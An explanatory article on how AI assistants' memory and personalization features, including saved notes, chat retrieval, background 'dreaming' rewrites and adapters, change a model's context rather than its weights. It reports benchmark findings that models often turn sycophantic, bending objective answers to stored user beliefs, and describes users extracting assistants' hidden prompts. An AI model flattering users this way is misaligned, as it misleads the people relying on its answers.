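# Product features marketed as learning from the user that involve no model learning

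## What can change in a deployed language model system

Companies that sell AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often tell customers that the assistant learns from them and gets better the longer they use it. These assistants combine a large language model, which is a program that produces text, with ordinary software. Usually the model doesn't change, however long someone talks to it. Instead, the software saves some text about the user and includes it in the model's input next time. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), a study of ways to store personal facts, notes that most personalization today keeps those facts outside the model, in a memory file or a searchable index. A few products do alter the model itself, and some companies use customers' conversations to help train the next model.

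### Weights and context

A language model is a very long list of numbers plus a recipe for combining them with text. The numbers are called weights, or parameters, and there can be hundreds of billions of them. Training sets their values. In the basic procedure, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual word slightly more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training adjust the weights again to favour replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. Running the finished model to get replies is called inference, and ordinary inference reads the weights but does not change them.

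The model's reply also depends on the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces that reply. The context includes the latest request, the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes the software has inserted. Much of this text never appears on the user's screen.

A formula keeps the two ingredients apart. A reply y is a random draw from the distribution

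p_θ(y | x, c)

where θ (theta) stands for the weights, x for the request and c for everything else in the context. The model builds a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

p_θ(y | x, c) = p_θ(y₁ | x, c) × p_θ(y₂ | x, c, y₁) × p_θ(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor contains both θ and c, so a change in either can change any word of the reply. Training changes θ, while notes, profiles and settings change c. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" when something in the context changes the model's behaviour and the weights stay fixed. Here, "parametric adaptation" means that data from a model's use changes its weights. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) uses "in-weight learning" for updates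 to the weights in general.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) states that if the weights θ are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input. This is very nearly right for a commercial product, but the company can also change how the software samples a reply and whether a filter blocks it, without changing θ or the context c. Because replies are sampled at random, the same weights and context can produce different answers on two tries, so a changed answer is weak evidence that anything in the system has changed.

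### Nothing stays behind in the model

A model can respond to the beginning of a long chat without remembering it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that the service is stateless: the developer sends the entire conversation again with each new message, and the model processes it from the start. Developers can also write the assistant's earlier turns themselves, and the model will continue from text it did not produce. In a newer option, still in beta, Anthropic's servers store the conversation between requests, but the stored copy is separate from the model and expires five minutes after the last request. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, also describes them as stateless. When one of its features stores a customer's data, the service retrieves the relevant part and adds it to the prompt.

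When a user closes a chat, the context, c, is lost unless the software has saved some of it, and the model's weights, θ, are the same as before the chat began.

### One set of weights for everybody

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), but they do not each have their own model. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were all loading the same unchanging file (quoted in Willison, 2024).

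Cost explains most of this. To produce a single token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. *Batching*, a short online explainer, points out that this read takes as long for one conversation as for 32. Providers therefore process many conversations together, producing one token for each on every pass through the weights. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, explained that a batch is efficient when reading the weights takes as long as the calculations for all the conversations in it. He estimated that an efficient batch for a large model has about 2,000 conversations or somewhat more, with a new batch starting about every 20 milliseconds. Without batching, he said, the economics can be a thousand times worse.

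If each user had private weights, the system could not batch requests from different users, since no two users could share a read of the weights. The weights would also need much more storage. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion weights, so at one byte per weight, a separate copy for each of ChatGPT's weekly users would take up about 840 billion gigabytes.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a single set of weights has to serve millions of people with different histories and has no mechanism for separating them. A reply can be tailored to one person only if the request includes information about that person.

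A provider can give a user their own weights without copying the whole model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one user, organisation or task that is added to the shared model. Apple, which lets app developers train adapters for its on-device model, explains that the original weights stay frozen and only the added matrices change. In the common design, LoRA, a layer that would normally multiply its input h by a large matrix W computes hW + hAB instead, where A and B are long and thin. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an A and a B of rank 8 (eight columns in A, eight rows in B) together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Storage for N users is then one base model plus N small adapters, which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) contrasts with the prohibitive storage needed for N full models. The server can also still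 batch requests from different users. In the serving systems that *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes, these requests share the much larger hW computation, and each adds its own hAB.

A company replaces the shared weights when it trains a new version, tests it and releases it to everybody. Each such fixed version is called a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a given model ID never change and that an updated model gets a new ID. However, some older short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, point to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The systems around the model, including the router that directs requests and the safety classifiers that screen them, can also change under a fixed ID and produce small differences in behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*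 (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. This order lets safety testers examine the same fixed model that the public will use.

### What can persist between sessions

Both the weights and the memory store persist from one chat to the next. The memory store is text or files, such as a list of facts or a profile of the user, that the software keeps outside the model and inserts into the context of later sessions. When the store is too large to insert whole, the software searches it for passages relevant to the current request, which is called retrieval. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats the context window as another layer that carries a system's abilities, alongside weights and external memory. However, the context does not persist on its own, and the software assembles it again for every reply.

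The surrounding program also lasts. It controls what goes into c, how often the model is called and what happens to the output. If a company rewrites its standing instructions, every user may get a noticeably different assistant, even though the weights are the same. The system may also include tools that the model can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a stock of scripts. A new tool can add an ability that conversation alone would not have produced. Some experimental systems let the model write this material itself. The agent in *Memento-Skills* keeps a library of skills and revises it based on how each task went, without updating any weights.

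Products differ widely in how much memory they keep between tasks. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents, which are assistants that write and run software. Five of them keep no memory between tasks. Codex CLI extracts memories from past sessions and consolidates them, while OpenCode saves every message and tool output so that users can resume where they stopped. The study does not count a file of instructions written by the user as memory, because the agent never updates it. That distinction seems sensible, though the two can look identical to the user.

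Some authors use the word "learning" only for changes to a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for example, says that a chatbot that recalls a user's name is only looking up information in its context. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses the word more broadly, applying it to an agent with frozen weights that solved more tasks once it could store corrections in an external memory.

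### Four questions and a misspelled name

Four questions establish what a feature does: what changes, whose data causes the change, who receives it, and how soon. The second and third are easy to confuse, but they often have different answers. For example, Microsoft's business customers can fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own data, and only the customer that supplied the data can use the result. One employee's documents may therefore change the replies a colleague gets, but not the replies a competitor gets from the same service.

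For example, a user named Katharyn dictates a letter, and the assistant spells her name "Katherine". She corrects it. To use invented numbers, the model's fixed weights might produce "Katherine" in 90 draws out of 100 and "Katharyn" in one without the correction. Once the correction is in the context, they produce "Katharyn" nearly every time. If a second user then dictates a message to a friend whose name sounds the same, the spelling that user gets depends on where the system stored the correction.

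| Where the correction goes | What changes | Whose data causes it | Who receives the change | How soon | What the second user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It stays in the chat | c, in this chat only | Katharyn's | Katharyn, until the chat ends | The next reply | "Katherine", as before |
| (b) The software saves a note | The memory store, and through it c in later chats | Katharyn's | Katharyn | Usually by the next chat | "Katherine", as before |
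| (c) The company includes it in the training data of the next version | θ, in a new snapshot | Katharyn's, pooled with many other people's | Everyone who uses the new version | On release, perhaps months later | Almost certainly "Katherine"; any shift in the odds applies to all users alike |
| (d) The company trains it into an adapter of her own | A small addition to θ, loaded only for her requests | Katharyn's | Katharyn | After a training run | "Katherine", as before |

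In case (a) Katharyn will have to make the same correction tomorrow. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a larger version of this problem, in which current agent systems discard the whole state of a session when it ends and a returning user has to explain the job from scratch.

A saved note spares her that only if the software inserts it into the context when the model writes her letter. The note's effect is also easy to undo, since deleting the note and any copies of it in the context restores the model's earlier output probabilities exactly.

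Case (c) is the only one of the four that changes the shared model, but it probably does the least for Katharyn. Her correction is one example among very many, and nothing in the new weights will indicate that she is the person dictating. For the correction to work through θ alone, it would have to make "Katharyn" more likely for every user, including those named Katherine. Training of this sort can pick up a pattern that many users' corrections share, for example that an assistant should ask how to spell a name before it signs a letter. The second user might well notice that change, but would have no reason to connect it with Katharyn.

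With an adapter, her history moves out of c and into the weights. *DPPM* (2026) proposes a personal model of this kind, written θ ⊕ Λ, which applies her adapter Λ to the frozen shared weights θ and leaves the interaction history out of the prompt. The second user's requests run without Λ, so nothing changes for that person. Unlike a note, an adapter takes part in every calculation, whatever the subject, so Katharyn's might make the model misspell other Katherines' names. Li trained adapters on invented facts about 20 test users, on a model of 1.2 billion weights, and they more than tripled the model's prediction error on text unrelated to those facts. It is less clear how much of this a user would notice. In Li's tests on stronger models already trained to follow instructions, adapters improved the answers to indirect questions about the user on average and made them worse for at most a fifth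 of users.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared adapters with retrieval on the same histories of 50 synthetic users. When asked about something a user had never mentioned, the retrieval system correctly said so 99% of the time. The adapter did so 8.7% of the time and otherwise tended to make up a plausible answer. Part of that gap came from the prompt, because only the retrieval system was instructed to say when a topic had not come up. With the same instruction, the adapter reached 53%. Adapters were better at matching a user's writing style on the study's main model, but that advantage nearly disappeared on a second model. This evidence suggests that a spelling, which is more a fact than a style, is better stored in a note than trained into an adapter.

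A company can also do several of these things with one correction. It might save Katharyn's note tonight and add the same chat to the training data for next spring's model. If that model spells her name correctly, the note is probably why, and she could check by deleting it and starting a new chat.

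## Preference settings, saved notes and retrieval from past chats

Katharyn could also have prevented the misspelling by typing her name into a settings box before dictating. ChatGPT and Gemini both have such a box, and both can save notes about the user and draw on old conversations. All of these features add text to the context, c, without changing the weights. The user writes the settings, the model usually writes the saved notes, and retrieval software selects passages from existing material.

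### Preference settings

ChatGPT has a box called custom instructions, where the user types anything ChatGPT should take into account, such as an occupation or a preference for short answers. The software adds that text to every conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a change takes effect immediately in all chats, including existing ones. The limit is 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid plans. Developers who build on OpenAI's models don't get the box. OpenAI tells them to use a system message, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, for a similar effect.

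When the feature came out in 2023, a user known as swyx got ChatGPT to print the text surrounding these instructions, and the software developer Simon Willison reposted it. The text described the user's entry as a profile that the model would see in all conversations, which meant it was "not relevant to 99% of requests". It included an instruction to consider how closely the request was related to the profile before answering. So the software copied in the whole profile every time and left the model to determine whether any of it was relevant.

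ChatGPT also has ready-made personalities, including Professional, Candid, Quirky and Cynical. OpenAI says that a personality changes the style and tone of replies, but not what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. If a user who has chosen Friendly asks for code to calculate shipping costs, the code should still be plain. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how the presets work, but the company's developer guide *Shaping your agent's personality* describes getting a similar result by writing a personality into the standing instructions. A preset is therefore probably a passage of instructions that OpenAI wrote in advance.

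Projects, which group related chats in one workspace, can have their own instructions. These take priority over the account-wide ones, according to the how-to site fone.tips. Such priorities are probably less firm than in ordinary software. OpenAI says only that a saved memory asking for serious replies "may override or reduce" the visible traits of the Quirky personality. If the memory and the personality setting are both text in the same context, the reply depends on how the model weighs them.

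Google's equivalent is "Instructions for Gemini", which still appears under its older name, "Saved info", in some places. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the examples "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car." The first is an instruction and the second is a fact about the user, but both go into the same list. Users can also add an entry by asking Gemini to remember something during a chat, which makes a setting hard to tell from a saved note.

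### Saved notes

In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a feature that saves a list of notes from conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions having a toddler who loves jellyfish. The model may write this down with or without being asked. The software adds the note, perhaps "Has a toddler who loves jellyfish", to a list stored separately from the chat. Since September 2024 it has also notified users when it updates the list. When the parent later opens a new chat and asks for help with a birthday card, the software puts the saved notes into the context along with the request, and the model suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

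Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the prompt in the simplest version of this arrangement as

p = [M ∥ q]

where M is the set of notes about the user, q is the new request, and ∥ means that the software joins the two pieces of text end to end. This version needs no search, because the whole of M goes in. Users have extracted the standing instructions of several assistants, and Pulipaka and colleagues take these as a sign that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The products differ more in when they write notes. ChatGPT can save one after any turn of the conversation, while Claude may do so at the end of a session.

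OpenAI promised in 2024 that ChatGPT's memory would get better the more people used it. In this design, M, the list of saved notes, grows with use. A longer list can make a birthday card more personal, but the model itself gets no better at writing birthday cards. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, would each have a separate memory, so users might have to repeat details they had already given to ChatGPT. That would be odd if the details were stored in a shared model's weights, but it is expected if they are kept in separate lists. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* reported in 2025 that Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, OpenAI's personalization lead, compared the first version of memory to a personalized notebook.

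OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in autumn 2026, now calls the list "legacy saved memories". The newer option is a broader summary that the software keeps rewriting in the background, a process sometimes called dreaming.

### Searching old conversations

A list of notes holds only what the user or the model picked out at the time. The full record is in the old chats, which are long. LongMemEval, a widely used test of chat memory, has 500 questions, each with a chat history. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that these histories average about 48 sessions and 104,000 tokens, and that a larger version has nearly 500 sessions and about a million tokens per history. Sending a history that long to the model with every request would be slow and expensive, so the software searches it first.

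The software usually splits old chats into passages, for example one for each turn. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model is trained so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the embedding model converts it too, and the software compares its vector with every stored vector. The software then adds the best-matching passages to the context as ordinary text.

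The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a request vector r and a passage vector d,

cos(r, d) = (r · d) / (‖r‖ × ‖d‖)

where r · d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖r‖ is the length of r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

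Suppose a user asks, "Where should I take my sister for lunch on Saturday?" and the request's vector is (2, 1, 2). The vectors in this made-up example have three entries, while real ones have hundreds or thousands.

| Stored passage | Vector d | r · d | ‖r‖ × ‖d‖ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love the noodle bar on Mill Street." | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 × 3 | 0.89 |
| "Draft a lunch-break policy for my office." | (0, 3, 4) | 11 | 3 × 5 | 0.73 |
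| "My sister has just found out she has coeliac disease." | (1, −2, 2) | 4 | 3 × 3 | 0.44 |

In the first row, r · d is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8, and dividing by 9 gives 0.89. If the software inserts the two best matches, the model receives the noodle bar and the office policy. It receives nothing about the sister's coeliac disease, which prevents her from eating wheat, so it may well recommend the noodle bar. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the request, and the coeliac passage, which matters most here, doesn't resemble it much. Inserting three passages would solve the problem here, but in a store of several thousand, the crucial passage might rank fortieth.

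This method is common enough that *Field-Theoretic Memory for AI Agents* (2026) uses it, with an OpenAI embedding model, as the standard baseline. Retrieval makes c depend on the request x, whereas a saved list is included in full for every request. Questions about lunch and tax therefore bring in different parts of the user's history. An assistant can seem to remember years of conversation even though each reply draws on only a few passages.

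### ChatGPT's chat history and Gemini's Personal Intelligence

In April 2025 OpenAI added past conversations to ChatGPT's memory, under a setting called "Reference chat history". OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that, with the setting on, ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it does with custom instructions. If someone once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when they ask what to have for lunch. Saved memories last until the user deletes them, but details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as worth remembering. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the reply, and that there is no storage limit on what it can reference.

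OpenAI's help pages don't disclose how ChatGPT finds this information. The software might compare vectors, match keywords or draw on a summary made earlier. The remembered details change over time, so at least some are probably processed notes rather than passages copied from the chats. Below a reply, ChatGPT may show a "Sources" list of the past chats, notes or files that contributed to it, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

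Gemini can also refer to past chats, a feature Google began extending to free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). With the user's permission, a related feature called Personal Intelligence also searches Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Google Photos and YouTube history, as well as saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping, according to Google. These connections are off by default. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing the family minivan's tyre size. Gemini suggested suitable tyres, citing road trips it had found in Google Photos, and read the licence plate off a picture.

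Google has disclosed more of its method than OpenAI has. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) notes that Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens, but a user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude, so the model calls search tools. If someone asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent emails for the booking, then looks for past restaurant reservations as a guide to the person's taste. The searches build on Google's work in dense retrieval, which compares vectors. A step called "context packing" selects and condenses the results to fit the context. Venkatachary doesn't explain how the software divides up emails and photos, how many results it keeps, or how context packing chooses among them.

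Woodward says Google does not train Gemini directly on the photos or emails in the minivan example, and Gemini only refers to them to produce the reply. Google does train on prompts and replies, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal data. Venkatachary adds that the training material includes summaries, excerpts and inferences used to help answer prompts. Part of an email can therefore enter a later model's training data if it was used to help answer a prompt, but this training played no part in how Gemini found the licence plate.

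### Stale, irrelevant and missing facts

Saved notes go out of date. When an Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its memory, the picture included a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married. Google warns that Gemini might similarly suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner.

If a user says that an old fact is wrong, the software can replace the note. Updating the note is harder when a later remark makes an earlier one false without mentioning it. *STALE* (2026) calls this an implicit conflict and tests for it with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Suppose a user mentions cycling to work in one chat and a broken leg in a later one. One type of question would ask whether the user still cycles to work. Another would assume that they do, for example by asking which jacket to wear for tomorrow's ride. A third would ask for something open-ended, such as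 a plan for Monday morning, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

Even when a new fact about the user has been saved, the reply may rely on the old one. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) proposes a method in which the system drafts a reply and checks the premises stated in it against memory. The system also lists what has changed about the user and checks the draft against each change. This second check is meant to catch premises that the draft leaves unstated. For example, a Monday plan that allows 20 minutes for the commute may assume that the user cycles without mentioning a bicycle.

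Facts also turn up where they don't belong. Willison asked ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume, and the picture also included a "Half Moon Bay" sign. When asked why, ChatGPT replied that Willison had mentioned being there before, according to Axios. Google calls it "tunnel vision" when, for example, the model plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. Sometimes the model draws the wrong conclusion from a genuine record. Woodward gives the example of a parent who has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course but loves the son who plays, not golf itself. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini mixed up real interests with experiments run to test it.

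Other facts never reach the model. Google warns that a summary of last month's activities might cover only a fraction of them. It also says that Gemini can overlook a correction, so someone who has said they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Either the search didn't find the correction, or the model had it in the context and gave it too little weight. OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to always keep in mind. This is sensible if the software loads those notes every time, because no search can then miss them, but it will also load them when they are irrelevant.

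*PersistBench* measures how well models handle that. It has 500 samples, each with a request and four to 16 invented notes about a user. In 200 of them, the notes include details from other parts of the person's life that are irrelevant to the request, to test whether these distort the reply. Another 200 test for sycophancy, where the model changes an answer that should be objective to suit the user's stored beliefs or identity. The last 100 require the notes, so that a model can't get a perfect score by ignoring them all. In the main test, all the notes go directly into the standing instructions, so a failed search can't cause a bad reply. A second model grades each reply in the first two groups from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counts as a failure.

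Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant details and 97% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using notes that were needed. The samples are deliberately difficult, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary replies go wrong. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of notes and requests that reliably made three models fail, then checked the top candidates on three others. The results also predate the models that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell. Still, they show that having the right notes in the context is not enough, because the model also has to leave most of them out of its answer.

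Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), tests whether a memory system can answer questions that require facts from several sessions without using any that later sessions have invalidated. The six systems it compares all use GPT-4o mini to write their answers, so any consistent difference in their scores comes from what each system stores and retrieves, not from the model's weights.

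### Deleting a memory and switching memory off

If Katharyn deletes the chat in which she corrected the spelling of her name, ChatGPT may still spell it correctly because the saved note is stored separately. If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT can still retrieve the spelling from the chat through "Reference chat history". OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from any files or connected apps that contain it.

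| What the user does | What this removes or stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a ChatGPT chat | The chat | Any saved memory made from it |
| Deletes a ChatGPT saved memory | The note, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The original chat |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT | Some future references to the fact | The fact, in its original source |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats, which OpenAI schedules for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
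| Turns off ChatGPT's Memory altogether | Personalization from memory | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may create new memories if the user turns Memory back on |
| Turns off Gemini's Memory | The addition of new facts | Facts already stored, and the chats |
| Disconnects an app from Gemini | Gemini's access to that app | Anything from the app that already appears in a past chat |

The last row is why Google describes deletion as a two-step process. If an old chat quoted a detail from an email, Gemini might still find that detail when the user only disconnects Gmail or only deletes the chat. Deleting an email may not affect Gemini's replies until days later. The Memory switch is separate from "Keep Activity", which controls whether Google saves chats to the user's account. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that Gemini can build memories only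 when "Keep Activity" is on.

Gemini users can turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat. If they do so partway through, Gemini can still use what they said earlier in that chat, since it remains in the context. One way to find out which mechanism a product uses is to compare its replies with the feature on and off. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Even with Memory off, ChatGPT may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

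These controls don't affect some copies of the user's data. Google keeps Gemini chats that human reviewers have looked at for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on. Deleting a note later removes it from future contexts but doesn't reverse any training that has already used it.

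## Profiles and agent notes that are rewritten in the background

OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a process called "dreaming" to their memory features. Between conversations, a model rereads past sessions and rewrites the stored text. This looks more like learning than a saved list does, because the assistant improves without anyone telling it to remember anything. If a user named Katharyn corrects the spelling of her name in three chats but never asks the assistant to remember it, a later rewrite may still add the correct spelling to her profile.

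Let M be the stored text, H the transcripts of past sessions, and d the instructions for the rewrite. The new text M′ is then a random draw from a model's output:

M′ ~ p_φ(· | d, M, H)

where φ (phi) stands for the weights of the model that does the rewriting. When the user later makes a request, the software puts all or part of M′ into the context, c, and a model with weights θ writes the reply. The two models may be the same or different. Both steps are ordinary inference, so φ and θ stay as they were and only the stored text changes. Each rewrite starts from the result of the one before, which lets improvements build up over months. Mistakes can build up in the same way, since a wrong guess in M′ becomes part of the input to the next rewrite.

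### ChatGPT's move from a list to a profile

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current version, describes two weaknesses of the saved memories launched in 2024. The model wrote them only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and they became outdated. The "Reference chat history" setting of April 2025 relied on the first version of dreaming. OpenAI kept the saved list alongside it because the company did not think that version was good enough to replace the list.

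At the time, outsiders had to work out how the feature worked. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, initially guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats in response to each request. An investigation by Johann Rehberger suggested a simpler method, in which the software kept a detailed summary of past conversations, updated it often and inserted it into every new chat. Users could get ChatGPT to print the summary by asking for the text under four headings, including "Helpful User Insights".

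Willison's copy listed Half Moon Bay as home and described a fondness for pelicans, with the months in which each subject had come up. It also gave the age of the account (237 weeks), the phone's software version and the number of messages with good or bad "interaction quality". Models sometimes garble text they copy from their context, but a model would be unlikely to invent details this specific. The profile probably also explains the "Half Moon Bay" sign in Willison's picture of the dog, since the town's name would already have been in the context when the request was made. Willison had to restart another experiment, which tested whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, after realizing that ChatGPT already had the town's name from earlier chats.

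The version that OpenAI released in June 2026 no longer needs the saved list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that it writes a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. A memory summary page shows the highlights, and users can correct them, add information, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. OpenAI says the page may leave out details that are less relevant or that come from sources it doesn't display individually. The old list showed each saved note, but the new page may not show the detail that shaped a particular reply.

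OpenAI's main example of what rewriting adds is a trip to Singapore. Before the trip, the memory might read "You're going to Singapore in July". Afterwards, the background process changes it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In the example, the user is back home in California and asks for takeaway that is still open. ChatGPT suggests places near the user's home if it has the updated memory, but with the stale one it lists all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is about five in the morning.

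The model needs only the old sentence and the current date to make this change. The user doesn't have to report that the trip is over, so the model assumes that it took place. If the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the rewrite could replace an outdated plan with a false memory that the trip happened.

### OpenAI's tests and the cost of rereading

OpenAI evaluates memory against three goals. The first is to carry useful context forward. In the company's example, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes, and recommends a particular trigger.

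The second goal is to follow the user's preferences and constraints, including ones mentioned long ago. When asked to plan the free days after a work trip to Singapore, ChatGPT without memory starts with the Marina Bay skyline. If it remembers that the user likes wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, it plans a day at the wildlife parks and puts air conditioning first in its hotel advice. The third goal is to stay current, as in the takeaway example.

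The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's tests, the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and for staying current from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. The new system still fails about one in six tests on facts and one in four on questions where the date matters.

These gains are large, but they may not all come from better stored text. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same model wrote the answers for every system, as was the case in the Memora benchmark. If a newer model wrote the 2026 answers, it might have made better use of the same notes.

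Background rewriting takes a lot of computing because the model has to process a great deal of text that nobody has just asked about. If each rewrite took 50,000 tokens of input and the service did one for each of 500 million people, a single round would take 25 trillion tokens. OpenAI says it has cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them the feature. It is also giving paying users more memory capacity. The company doesn't explain how it achieved the reduction, but a smaller model, shorter inputs or less frequent rewrites could each have contributed.

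### Memory files for Claude agents

Anthropic's version is a memory feature for Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers. The feature entered public beta in April 2026. The service runs agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a file system and a command line.

Each session starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a developer can attach a memory store, which appears to the agent as a folder of text documents. Claude reads, searches and edits these documents with the same commands it uses for other files. The software also adds a short description of the folder to the standing instructions, so that Claude knows where to look. The documents enter the context only when Claude opens them, so a note in a file it never opens can't affect its work. ChatGPT's 2025 profile, by contrast, went into every new chat.

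A session can use up to eight stores, each with up to 10,000 documents. The service saves a new version of a document after each change and records which session made it, so a developer can trace a bad note and restore an earlier version. The service may delete past versions after 30 days, but it always keeps the recent versions of a document still in use.

Several agents can share a store, and the developer can give some of them read-only access. In *Memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, demonstrated this with agents that respond to faults in a company's computer systems. The agents could only read the store that held the company's standard procedures, but they could write to a second store. One agent investigated an alert and recorded its findings there. When the same alert came in again minutes later, a different agent read the note and didn't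 have to repeat the work.

Katharyn's correction affects only her if it is saved in a private note. But if her employer attaches one writable store to the agents of all its staff, her correction could also change the replies her colleagues get, with no change to the weights. For example, a colleague who dictates a message to a Katherine might get "Katharyn".

### How a dream rewrites the files

Agents add notes in the middle of other work, and each one sees only its own session. Over many sessions, a store of notes collects duplicates, contradictions and outdated facts. Anthropic announced a remedy on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The company's documentation defines a "dream" as a single job that reviews past sessions and reorganizes a store.

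The developer supplies one existing store and between one and 100 session transcripts, and chooses which Claude model to use (Anthropic's *Dreams*). The developer can also add instructions of up to 4,096 characters on what to focus on, such as coding style preferences. An instruction to change a single sentence usually has no effect, because the model writes a new synthesis instead of editing line by line. According to *Agents that remember*, a set of notes on an Anthropic workshop, a coordinating agent gives each transcript to a separate sub-agent, and the sub-agents work in parallel. The job takes from a few minutes to a few hours. Anthropic charges by the token, so the cost rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text.

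In Mahes's demonstration, the job covered a week of sessions and found that several agents had received alerts exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use elsewhere in the system. No single agent had detected this pattern, because each had seen only one incident. The job added a note for future agents that badly designed retries might be making the original fault worse. It also merged five duplicate entries, removed an outdated one, and marked another as accurate after checking it against the transcripts.

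Mahes gave three reasons for doing this outside the sessions. A separate process can compare many agents' work, it can focus on the quality of the notes while the agents focus on their tasks, and it doesn't slow the agents down.

By default, a dream writes to a copy of the store. The developer can read the result, then either attach it to future sessions or discard it. Anthropic's developer reference also includes an option called "update_existing", which writes the result straight into the original store without requiring a person to approve it. Developers can also schedule dreams to run regularly. If a developer uses both, agents could act on rewritten notes that nobody has read.

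Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the legal AI company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks in its tests once it used dreaming. The agents' notes covered ways around problems with particular file types and tools, which a text file can hold well. Anthropic doesn't give the starting completion rate, so the increase could be from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. Some of the benefit of memory doesn't depend on dreaming. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, published before dreaming launched, reports that Rakuten's agents made 97% fewer errors on their first attempts when they could keep notes between sessions.

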